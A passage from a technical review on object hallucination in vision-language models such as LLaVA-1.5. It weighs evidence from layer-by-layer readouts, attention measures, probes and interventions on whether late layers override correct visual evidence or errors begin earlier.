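Large late revisions are therefore common in ordinary text, especially for names and dates. The divergence doesn't show whether these revisions are improvements, but DoLa's results offer some indirect evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the method raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful and informative answers from 26.9% to 40.8%. But for longer texts and reasoning problems, the best results came from subtracting lower layers. This supports the idea that predictions generally improve with depth, but provides little evidence about the last few layers.

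### What late revision gains and loses

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked how the top predicted word changed across layers in four text-only models, the newest being Llama-3-8B from 2024. They used the tuned lens, an intermediate readout that applies a small trained correction to each hidden state before the output head. In the first layers, the top prediction was usually a very common word, and later layers replaced about 60 to 80% of these early predictions.

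The timing depended on the type of word. In Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, which both have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For correct factual answers of several tokens, the first token became the top prediction around layer 25. Object names in captions are also content words, so many of them would probably become the top prediction fairly late even when they are right.

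Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in tasks with a fixed set of answers. The models moved the valid answers to the top ranks in the first half of their layers and chose between them in the second half. When Pythia-6.9B classified the sentiment of a text, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer, so a late switch to "negative" may be how this model gets negative texts right. POPE's yes/no questions also have a fixed set of answers, and a late change from "yes" to "no" could be equally ordinary, though results from text-only models aren't enough to show that.

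Gupta and colleagues checked the two phases without a readout by using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. They copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did it in the later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". So the model does switch from collecting options to choosing among them, and the switch isn't just an artefact of the tuned lens.

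Most of these changes happen well before the last two or three layers, where the override view places the damage. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports figures for the last layer of a 12-layer, text-only model run on 204,800 tokens. With the tuned lens, the top-ranked word was the true next word for 37.3% of tokens before the last layer and 39.0% after it. For 3.0% of tokens, the true word ranked first only after the last layer. Since the net gain was 1.7 percentage points, the last layer must have replaced a correct top-ranked word with a wrong one for at least 1.3% of tokens.

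The last layer of this small model thus changes correct predictions to wrong ones fairly regularly, but it corrects more predictions than it spoils. Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer experiment used only captions that ended in a hallucination, so it includes none of these corrections.

### Late changes in accurate and hallucinated words

The main source on vision-language models is the work of Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025). In *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, they took a readout after every layer, mainly of LLaVA-1.5, and marked each layer at which the top predicted word changed. They first converted all words to lower case, so that a change from "apple" to "Apple" would not count. This precaution is sensible because *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that answers form in lower case in the middle layers and are capitalized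 in later layers. Without the conversion, a model that had settled on the right answer much earlier could seem to change its prediction near the end.

Lyu and colleagues saw late shifts in both accurate and hallucinated output and call them "an inherent property of LVLMs". Simple words such as "of" and "image" had settled by the middle layers, but words with more content kept changing, often in the last two layers. In one case "black" changed to "red", which was wrong, and in another "side" changed to "brick", which was right.

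The change to "brick" may not have corrected an error. Lyu and colleagues also tracked "walk", so the candidates were probably "sidewalk" and "brick sidewalk", both of which would be true. Late changes between two acceptable continuations may well be the most common sort. But the paper relies mostly on example captions, which show that late shifts occur with both right and wrong words, though not that they are equally common with both.

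The change to "red" occurred with a picture of a black apple. The correct word, "black", became the top prediction around layer 17, about when the model's attention concentrated on the apple, and stayed there until "red" replaced it in the last two layers. This is a clear late override, and most people would guess that the model's learned association between apples and red caused it.

Lyu and colleagues looked for the source of "red" by splitting each layer into its two updates to the hidden state, one from attention and one from the feed-forward block. They treat attention updates as visual perception and feed-forward updates as stored knowledge. They applied the output head to each update separately and listed the five top-ranked words. "Red" did not rank first in any update, but it persisted among the lower-ranked candidates. Lyu and colleagues propose that it gathered support over many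 layers until it had more in total than "black".

An example with invented logits, leaving out normalisation, shows how this could work. Suppose that "black" leads "red" by 6 to 3 in the residual stream. The next update adds 3 to "shiny" and 2 to "red", the following one adds 3 to "round" and 2 to "red", and neither changes "black". "Red" now leads "black" by 7 to 6, although it received only the second-largest increase in each update. Anyone who tracked only the leading word would see an abrupt switch at the second update, even though "red" had risen just as much at the first.

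If a single late feed-forward block had added the stored fact that apples are red and so determined the output, "red" should have ranked first in that block's update. It did not, so the example is evidence against a single late burst of stored knowledge. It is weaker evidence against language priors in general, because a prior could also act through small contributions in many layers. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that a word that never ranks first in any update is probably a hallucination. That holds only if accurate words usually rank first in at least one update, which a set of examples cannot establish.

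### Grammar in the last layer

Some late changes may have more to do with grammar than with the image. In the ranking study by Li, Shi and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 shifted from content words to function words at the last layer, which suggests this. They found a similar early peak of content words in Shikra, another open model from 2023.

To compile their word lists, the researchers gave GPT-4o each image with its caption and asked which contents the caption described correctly, made up or left out. They looked up the first token of each listed word in every layer's readout at every caption position, and averaged the ranks. They acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes and that readouts become less reliable further from the last layer.

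Averaging over all positions affects how to interpret the peak. In the caption "a man on a motorcycle", the model has to write "a" before "motorcycle". If the hidden state after "a man on" already represents the coming object, an intermediate readout could rank "motorcycle" first, and the last layers would then have to raise "a" to keep the sentence grammatical. On a plot, "a" would seem to suppress the correct object, even though the object would appear one word later. The late rise of "and" in the motorcycle caption studied by Zhou and colleagues may be an example. A simple test would be to check whether the object that lost its lead appears in the next few words.

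This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Gupta and colleagues, in which function words became the top prediction much earlier than content words. The order was the same when they recorded the last time a word became the top prediction instead of the first. So at least in text-only models, words like "and" and "a" usually become the top prediction before the final layer. Their late surges may be limited to positions where the model has predicted a content word that does not fit yet.

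The peak in content words also doesn't mean that the second-to-last layer is more faithful to the image, because hallucinated words peaked there too. When Li, Shi and colleagues added that layer's logits to the final ones, raising the added logits' weight from 10% to 30% increased the share of captions containing a hallucinated object from 48.2% to 62.0%. When they used the average of the five layers before the last instead, the same increase in weight lowered the share from 45.8% to 42.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that the model is right until the last layer, where it goes wrong.

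### Accuracy at different exit layers

If late layers mainly damage correct answers, a model should do better when it stops before them. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlight and Shadow*, decoded answers to POPE questions from each layer of LLaVA-1.5 and its 2024 successor, LLaVA-NeXT. In both models, hallucination rates were highest in the shallow layers, peaking at 60.87% in LLaVA-1.5 and 44.44% in LLaVA-NeXT. The rate then declined more or less steadily to the last layer in LLaVA-1.5, but in LLaVA-NeXT it fell and then rose again in the deeper layers.

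The decline in LLaVA-1.5 is hard to reconcile with the override view, which is based largely on evidence from that model. On these questions, LLaVA-1.5's later layers removed more hallucinations than they introduced. But the late rise in LLaVA-NeXT is what the override view predicts.

The high rates in the shallow layers are less informative because early readouts are often meaningless. If a readout gave "yes" to everything, its answer for every absent object would count as a hallucination, whatever the hidden state contained. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the high rates to language patterns that dominate before the model has connected the image to the text.

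Wu and colleagues also measured how accurately each layer recognised objects. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy peaked at layer 25 and then dropped by 4.45%. In LLaVA-NeXT, it peaked at layer 17 and then dropped by 11.12%. They call this "seeing-then-forgetting" and accept the override view. In their main example, the correct answer, "using laptop", peaks at layer 25, but "reading book" ranks higher at the final layer.

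In LLaVA-1.5, recognition got worse in the last layers while hallucinations mostly kept declining. Both can happen if the model's answers shift from "yes" to "no", since it would then invent fewer objects and miss more real ones. If so, the late layers may have raised the amount of evidence the model needs to answer "yes" without losing any of that evidence. Measuring error rates separately for present and absent objects at each layer would settle this.

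Newer models give some support to the view that late layers help. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested early exits in Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model, on questions about images. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18, rose notably after it and kept improving at deeper exits, without the late decline seen in LLaVA-NeXT.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) provides an even clearer case of a late improvement. Its images show objects with an essential part edited out, and the model has to recognise that the part is not visible. For 448 edited images and their originals, the researchers recorded the probability of the answer "not visible" after each of the model's 36 layers. They then calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edited image gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was mostly near or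 below 0.5 in the middle layers. It fell to 0.29 five layers before the end, then rose to 0.69 at the last layer, its highest value.

Reversing the answers would turn the 0.29 into 0.71, slightly better than the final result. The hidden state at that layer therefore distinguished edited from original images, but the output head mapped the difference to the wrong answer, and the last five layers corrected this. Someone who read the model's answer at that layer would have wrongly concluded that it saw the opposite of what the image showed.

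### Consulting the image near the output

The override view also implies that the late layers rely on text more than on the image. Song and colleagues tested at which layers models need the image by zeroing the features at all image positions, one layer at a time, in seven models on six question-answering benchmarks. Zeroing them in the shallow layers sharply reduced accuracy, but doing so beyond layers 18 to 20 had little effect, which suggests that the relevant visual information had already moved to the text positions.

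Four of the older models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, showed a second drop much later, around layer 29 in the LLaVA models. Song and colleagues call this a "review" phase, in which the model uses the image again shortly before it answers. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no sign of a second drop. If this interpretation is right, some late surges in LLaVA-1.5 could be corrections based on the image.

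Song and colleagues found that zeroing the image features at layer 22 did little harm, while zeroing them at layer 29 lowered accuracy. These results support a late review only if the intervention affected one layer and left the image features intact for the layers above. If the zeros at layer 22 carried forward, layer 29 also received damaged features, and accuracy should have dropped at least as much as it did when layer 29 was zeroed. The drop at layer 29 would then need another explanation, such as that layer being unusually sensitive to zeros.

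Attention patterns offer some independent support, but studies differ on the timing. Song and colleagues compared each layer's attention over the image with that of the last layer. In the two LLaVA models, the difference was small for several layers and then grew again at layer 29. Lyu and colleagues found that attention to the image declined slightly between layers 17 and 26, spread to new regions from layer 27 and rebounded in the last layer. Wu and colleagues, however, found that attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5 was highest at layer 25, within the range where Lyu and colleagues saw a decline. High attention also does not guarantee that visual information affects the answer. These findings indicate that LLaVA-1.5 still attends to the image in its late layers, but they do not establish that this attention causes the late changes of word.

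### The reply from the override view

Proponents of the override view can accept much of this evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that DoLa was made for factual questions in text-only models. Answers to those questions have to come from stored knowledge, so it helps when late layers add it. In a caption, the answer is in the image, and the same knowledge may cause the error. On this reading, the same process produces both "Olympia" and the red apple, but it is harmful only in the second case.

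If that is right, DoLa should do little for captions. Wang and colleagues tested it on four models from 2023, using ordinary decoding that always picks the most probable word. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 45.0% to 47.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and hardly changed in MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. But it fell from 58.8% to 48.4% in InstructBLIP, and the override view does not explain why subtracting the earlier predictions helped that model.

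A second reply is that a normal process can still cause errors. Late layers may improve most predictions but replace a correct object with a familiar one in others. The figures from *Darkness Visible* are compatible with this, since they show gains and losses at the same layer. The override view needs evidence that the layers act differently when a model hallucinates.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such evidence, including from newer models. It divides a model's components into a pathway that supports answers based on the image and another that pushes towards errors from language priors. It uses intermediate readouts to compare how much the layers of each pathway contribute in correct and hallucinated samples. In LLaVA, Qwen3-VL and two sizes of InternVL3, the balance differed between the two groups of samples in the predicted direction,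 by 0.65 to 1.25 standard deviations, which is moderate to large.

As in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, some difference between the groups is inevitable. The layers in the harmful pathway are also not necessarily the last ones. In a fifth model, Llama-3.2-Vision, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. That model takes in the image through separate attention layers between the ordinary ones, and the researchers argue that a layer-by-layer readout does not suit this design.

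## The view that the error starts before the late layers

A late surge may only reveal a mistake that began earlier. Readouts at the last position show only what the output head can translate into words. If the middle layers gather too little information from the image, or gather it from the wrong region, the model may already be likely to produce a wrong word well before that word ranks high in any readout. Researchers who hold this view therefore also measure where the model attends, cover parts of the image, and test how early they can predict an error.

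### Attention to the image in the middle layers

Jiang and colleagues, who took the readouts at image positions described earlier, base their case mainly on attention. At each position, an attention head distributes weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier ones. Their visual attention ratio is the share of this weight that falls on the image:

$$\text{VAR}^{(l,h)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^{(l,h)}$$

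Here $A_i^{(l,h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to visual token $i$ when the model is about to produce a word, and $n$ is the number of visual tokens.

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail, which gave 4,397 words for real objects and 1,842 for hallucinated ones. For real objects, attention to the image was high from layer 5 to layer 26. They split this range at layer 19, where the readouts at the image positions begin to match the patches. In layers 5 to 18, which they call "visual information enrichment", the last position collects information from the image. In layers 19 to 26, which they call "semantic refinement", the attention blocks contribute more to predicting the right word.

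The difference between real and hallucinated objects appeared in the first stage. Jiang and colleagues averaged the ratio over all heads and summed it over layers 5 to 18. The mean total was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, an average of about 12% and 9% of the model's attention per layer. The total was also higher for real objects in LLaVA-1.5-13B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. In the paper's example images, the heads' attention overlapped less for hallucinated objects. When the model correctly wrote "bus", the heads focused on the bus, but when it wrote "people" about a picture without any, different heads focused on different objects. Jiang and colleagues speculate that the model mixes features of several objects and misinterprets the mixture.

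They also tested an intervention in one range of layers at a time, counting hallucinations with CHAIR. Before the softmax that produces the attention weights, they raised each visual token's score by half the average absolute score that the heads gave it.

| Layers with boosted attention | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% |
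| 0 to 4 | 31.0% | 10.4% |
| 5 to 18 | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| 19 to 26 | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| 27 to 31 | 53.4% | 15.7% |

This is stronger evidence than the difference in attention, because it shows the effect of changing the model. If LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated because its last layers attended too little to the image, increasing that attention should have reduced hallucinations. But a language prior could also act through the late feed-forward blocks, which this intervention does not change directly.

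Some of the improvement probably came from captions mentioning fewer objects. Boosting attention in layers 5 to 18 slightly lowered the F1 score for objects in the captions, from 76.7 to 76.1. Since far fewer of the mentioned objects were wrong, the captions must also have left out more of the real ones. A slightly stronger boost cut the share of captions with a hallucination to 1.0%, but F1 fell to 49.3. Other interventions work best at different depths. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that its method, which uses features extracted from a chosen layer, generally reduced hallucinations most in the middle-to-late layers of both models examined.

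### The effect of a word's position

Later studies cast doubt on the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects. Models tend to hallucinate towards the end of a long caption, and their attention to the image declines as the caption grows. In all eight models covered by *IKOD* (2025), hallucinated objects came later in the caption than real ones on average. Real objects could receive more attention only because the model mentions them earlier.

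Suppose that early in a caption, real objects receive 14% of attention and hallucinated ones 15%, and that late in a caption the figures are 8% and 9%. Hallucinated objects get more attention in both places. But if 80% of real objects and only 20% of hallucinated ones come early, the overall averages are 12.8% for real objects and 10.2% for hallucinated ones.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found such a reversal in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 5,000 MSCOCO images and measured attention to the 20 most-attended patches. Hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones at most caption positions. Repetition also affected the comparison, because the first mention of an object draws more attention than later mentions, and models repeat real objects more often. When they compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between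 real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested how an object's position in a caption affects the attention measure from Jiang and colleagues. They took captions from LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved the mention earlier, and recomputed the measure. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the mention in roughly the same place. By this comparison, position accounted for about 93% of the change in the measure. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a word's position alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.83, slightly better than the attention measure's 0.81. In the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the attention measure did better, at 0.79 against 0.74.

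The total amount of attention in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence of an early error, at least in LLaVA-1.5. The results of boosting attention do not depend on this comparison, but shorter captions could partly explain them, since hallucinations are most common late in a caption.

### Equal attention but different words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Attention, Different Truths* that what the model attends to matters more than how much it attends. When LLaVA-1.5-7B produced an object word while describing 500 MSCOCO images, its attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27. The amount of attention in these layers did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects. The same was true at the corresponding stage of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and the 2024 model Qwen2-VL-7B.

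Wang, Yang and colleagues then applied the output head to the hidden states of the visual tokens that received the most attention. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", those tokens gave words or fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a "cell phone", its attention was on a blurry patch of ground, and the readout gave no matching word. They turned this into a detector that flags an object as hallucinated if none of the three most attended visual tokens gives a similar word. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the measure from Jiang and colleagues.

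To learn why the model attended to these regions, the researchers covered them in the image and had the model write a new description. If the hallucinated object disappeared, they attributed the hallucination to "visual uncertainty", meaning the model had misread an ambiguous region. In one example, the model had produced "handbag" while attending to folds of clothing and small shadows. If the object remained, they attributed the hallucination to a "contextual prior", such as the expectation that a kitchen contains a microwave. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual priors.

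This ratio may overstate the role of misread regions. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report how often a hallucination disappears when they cover an unrelated region of the same size. The model rewrites the whole caption after each change, so an object it had only narrowly favoured might disappear for other reasons. In the handbag example, the new caption also mentions two parked cars, while the old one mentioned one car.

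"Misread" also describes the readouts only loosely. The readout gave "bottle" for the region linked to the false "handbag", and "truck" or "motor" for the region linked to a false "bicycle". If the model had simply mistaken a patch for a bicycle, one might expect the readout to give "bicycle". The patch evidently contributed to the error, but the wrong word may have come from a later step that combined the patch with the rest of the scene and the text.

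The errors from contextual priors fit the override view better. According to the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*, the attended regions in these cases often gave words for objects that were in the image. When the model hallucinated a microwave, for example, the region gave "vent". The model had correct visual information at the image positions and still produced the word the context suggested. If the two-to-one ratio is roughly right, about a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's object hallucinations are of this kind.

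### Relevant and misleading regions

In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a control region. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B adversarial POPE questions, and the model correctly answered 1,200 of 1,263 questions about visible objects. The researchers paired each of the 63 errors with a correct answer about the same type of object at a similar size.

In each image they covered either the object or a control region of equal area, and measured how much the margin between the "yes" and "no" logits fell. Covering the object lowered this margin by 3.32 more than covering the control region when the original answer was correct, but by only 0.57 more when it was wrong. The wrong answers therefore depended little on the object, unlike the correct ones.

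They used the same pairs to find the layers at which the model attended to the object. Large objects attract more attention simply because they cover more patches, so the measure corrects for size:

$$\text{enrichment} = \log_2 \frac{\text{object's share of attention to the image}}{\text{object's share of the image patches}}$$

An object that covers 10% of the patches and receives 20% of the attention has an enrichment of 1. Correct and incorrect cases looked similar in the early layers and then separated. The average gap in enrichment was 0.79 in layers 10 to 20, which on this logarithmic scale means the object received about 1.7 times as much attention in correct cases as in incorrect ones. In layers 21 to 31, the gap was 0.32, or about 1.25 times as much attention.

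The models' use of the image thus differs between answers well before the last few layers, as the early-error view predicts. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret the smaller late gap as a loss of access to the evidence. But it could also mean that the information has already reached the last position, so the model no longer needs to attend to the object. Experiments in which Song and colleagues zeroed the image features suggest that much of this transfer is complete by layers 18 to 20.

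In all 63 of these errors, the model answered "no" about an object that was in the image, so the figures of 0.79 and 0.32 describe missed objects, not hallucinated ones. A separate experiment tested for object hallucination, the opposite error, with questions about absent objects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 such questions. For each error, Li, Wang and colleagues covered the real object that had attracted the most attention relative to its size in the middle layers. They also covered a control region for comparison. They report results for 136 of these errors, matched with correct rejections, where the control region did not overlap any annotated object. Covering the real object corrected 23.5% of these hallucinations, while covering the control region corrected 2.2%. Some false answers therefore depend on a particular wrong object, such as a motorcycle when the question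 is about a bicycle.

The same result limits how many hallucinations this explanation can account for. Covering the object most likely to have misled the model removed only about a quarter of the errors, compared with two thirds in the caption experiment. A yes/no question that names the object may make the error harder to remove, and several regions of the image may support the same wrong answer. Covering part of the image changes the input to every layer, so neither experiment shows where inside the model the error occurs.

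### Predicting an error before the first word

If the error starts early, signs of it should be present before the model answers. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks. Each model first answered the questions, and GPT-4 labeled the answers that contained a hallucination. This category was broader than object hallucination and included completely incorrect answers to questions about mathematics or text in an image.

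They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict these labels from the model's state before it generated any words. One set of probes used only the averaged output of the vision encoder. Others used the hidden state at the last visual token or at the end of the question, after each of five layers spread through the model. The table gives the AUROC of the encoder probes and the end-of-question probes for six of the models.

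| Model | Vision encoder | First layer | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

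The best layer was the last one in Gemma-3 and the one halfway up in Molmo and Llama-3.2-Vision. In FastVLM, no position gave good predictions, and the best came from the last visual token (0.71). Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of some models hold richer information about the image and the question, and that later layers lose part of it as they specialise in producing the next word.

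These scores do not show that the error has already happened. In Qwen2.5-VL, a probe predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.79 from the vision encoder's output, which contains no information about the question. The probe had probably learned which kinds of images tend to come with difficult questions. Hallucination rates varied by subject, from about 6% to 47%. If half of the questions had an error rate of 47% and the other half 7%, a probe that only distinguished the two halves would reach an AUROC of 0.75.

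The results by subject suggest this is part of the explanation. Averaged across models, the AUROC was only 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity, and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for the small group of questions about time and video. But it was 0.86 for questions about attributes such as colours and counts, so the probes must also detect differences between questions on the same subject.

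Even perfect prediction of errors from early layers would not show when the errors occur. A photograph of a blue banana and a question about its colour are both in the input from the start. A probe on the first layer could therefore learn that questions about oddly coloured objects often lead to errors, even if the model favoured "blue" up to layer 28 and switched to "yellow" only at the end. Early prediction is as compatible with the override view as with the view that the error starts earlier.

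Establishing a cause requires an intervention, such as changing an early hidden state and checking whether the hallucination disappears. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports a test of this type, in which suppressing a set of components cut object hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The components were chosen for their effect on hallucination rather than their depth, so the result does not show whether the error starts early or late.

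### Hidden states that differ from their context

Du, Zhan and Yang (2026), in *ROT*, argue against the language prior more directly. They reason that if a model hallucinates because it relies too much on text, its hidden state should resemble the text context unusually closely. To test this, they built two context vectors at each layer, one for text and one for the image:

$$C_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \tilde{A}_j x_j \qquad C_V = \sum_{i \in \text{image}} \tilde{A}_i x_i$$

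Here $x$ is a hidden state from the previous layer and $\tilde{A}$ is its attention weight, rescaled so that each group's weights sum to 1. They then measured the cosine similarity of each vector to the hidden state of the current word, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In 3,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hidden states of hallucinated words were less similar to both the text and the image than those of other words. In one picture of a skateboarder, the hallucinated "bench" had a similarity of 0.41 to the text and 0.24 to the image, while the real "fence" scored 0.54 and 0.36. Overall, hidden states deviated most from their context in layers 6 to 26. Du and colleagues first conclude that reliance on text alone is "insufficient" to explain this behaviour, but later say that the behaviour "profoundly refutes the simplistic language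 prior assumption".

The cautious version is easier to defend. A language prior need not make the hidden state resemble the average of the preceding words. "Microwave" is a likely word in the description of a kitchen, but its hidden state need not look like those of "kitchen" and "oven". Du and colleagues also take the hidden state after the attention block and before the feed-forward block. If feed-forward blocks supply the prior, as Guo and colleagues argue, this measurement misses what the current layer's block adds. The analysis also does not control for a word's position, which proved important for attention.

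The intervention has two parts. When a hidden state in layers 6 to 26 deviates strongly, the intervention rotates it back towards a mixture of the two context vectors without changing its length. In the later layers, a step called smoothing blends each hidden state with the one from the layer before. With both parts, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions containing a hallucinated object fell from about 54% to 33.0%.

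The smoothing has a simple interpretation that matters for the override view. If a layer adds an update $u$ to the previous hidden state, blending gives

$$\gamma h_{l-1} + (1-\gamma)(h_{l-1} + u) = h_{l-1} + (1-\gamma)u$$

so it just shrinks the late update by a fixed proportion. Without any rotation in the middle layers, smoothing alone lowered the share of captions with a hallucination to 40.5%, nearly as far as rotation alone (38.2%). By the per-object measure, rotation had the larger effect, reducing hallucinated objects from 15.7% to 8.3%, compared with 12.4% for smoothing. Weakening the late layers therefore helped LLaVA-1.5-7B considerably, which is hard to explain if those layers only reveal an earlier mistake. In Qwen2-VL-7B, smoothing had little effect on the share of captions with a hallucination, which fell only from 24.2% to 23.4%.

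### Which errors begin early

The early-error view is most convincing when the model never makes good use of the relevant part of the image. It explains why LLaVA-1.5 misses objects that are present and why covering a misleading object sometimes removes a hallucination. It may also explain the quarter of MiniGPT-4's errors that did not fit the override pattern.

This view is weaker at explaining cases where the right word leads for many layers and then loses. For example, the model had evidently recognised the colour of the black apple in the picture well before the last layers changed "black" to "red". The hallucinated microwave is similar, because the attended region still gave the correct word "vent". The DeCo probes could often detect from LLaVA's hidden states that a hallucinated object was absent, which also suggests that many errors are not simple failures of recognition.

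Many hallucinations probably depend on both weak visual evidence before the late layers and a late push towards the wrong answer. In the blue umbrella example, "blue" led "green" by 1 logit at layer 28, and the remaining layers shifted the difference by 2 logits towards "green", which put it ahead by 1. If the middle layers had gathered clearer evidence and given "blue" a lead of 3, the same late push would have left "blue" ahead by 1. A late push of less than 1 logit would also have prevented the error.

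## Does an intermediate readout show what the model has computed?

All three views apply the output head to hidden states it was not trained to decode. If this distorts the readouts from earlier layers, a correct word may seem to lead at layer 25 even though the model was already heading toward a different word. A late surge may then mean only that the hidden state has reached a form the output head can decode.

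### Why the output head can misread earlier layers

The model's actual logits depend on the hidden state after layer $l$ plus everything the later layers add to it:

$$\text{logits} = W \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l + u_{l+1} + \dots + u_L)$$

Here $u_k$ is the total update from layer $k$, and $L$ is the last layer. The logit lens leaves out all the later updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that this assumes they are zero on average. If the later layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the earlier layers can come to depend on it during training, and a readout that omits it is systematically wrong.

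In the blue umbrella example, the layers after layer 28 shifted the gap by 2 logits towards "green". If they made the same shift for every picture, "blue" would need a lead of more than 2 at layer 28 to win. Its lead of 1 would then already mean that the model will answer "green", even though the readout gives "blue" a probability of 0.72. One could still call this fixed shift a language prior, but it would not be a response to this picture.

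The paper measured such bias by averaging each word's probability over a large sample of text, once in the readout and once in the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text-only model from 2021, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A gap of 4 bits means the readout gives words that are likely in the final output about a sixteenth of their final probability, on a geometric average. For comparison, the final outputs of two text-only Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

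Hidden states also change form from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, two dimensions with extremely large values appear at layer 4, and the overall pattern of variation then drifts steadily with depth. In many models, this pattern changes sharply at the last layer, the only one the output head was trained on. In two other text-only models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the readout's top word in more than half the layers was often the input word at that position rather than a plausible next word.

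### A correction for each layer

The correction in the tuned lens has two trained parts, a matrix and a vector:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W \cdot \text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ can supply what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the directions used at layer $l$ to those used at the last layer. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the readout matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This took 250 steps and about 65 million tokens of text. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, training does little to teach the correction facts that the model does not use.

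In text-only models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better. To test whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, the researchers found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, then erased them while the model was running. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (rank correlation 0.89). In Pythia-160M, changes to the hidden state moved the lens's output and the model's final output in more similar directions at later layers, and the match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

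The paper also repeated Halawi and colleagues' experiments on misleading labels, using three models on which the logit lens works poorly. When the labels were wrong, accuracy peaked 40 to 45% of the way through the layers and fell to chance by the end. An ill-fitting output head therefore does not fully explain the late decline in those text-only experiments.

A tuned lens has its own bias because it is trained to predict the model's final output, including its mistakes. If the hidden state at layer 20 already contains signs that the model will end up with "green", the lens may show "green" there before the model has made the change. A late override that is still visible through a tuned lens is therefore stronger evidence than one seen through a logit lens. But if the override disappears with a tuned lens, this does not prove that the middle layers favoured the wrong word all along.

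### Tuned lenses on vision-language models

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024). They asked the models whether an object was in a picture and tracked the probability of "yes" at the answer position through the layers.

On MSCOCO photographs, this probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it settled. The leading answer switched between "yes" and "no" more often when the researchers added noise to the image or asked about less prominent objects, so reversals between layers are not unique to the uncorrected logit lens. Under heavy noise, "yes" often kept a high probability in the middle layers and lost it only towards the end. The noise had removed much of the visual evidence, so the "yes" in the middle layers may have been partly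 a default answer, even though the later drop looks like an override of visual evidence.

The researchers trained these lenses on text alone, so the corrections may fit less well when a prompt contains an image. There is some evidence, though only from text, that a lens still works after its model is trained further. A lens trained for LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it that is also the language model in LLaVA-1.5.

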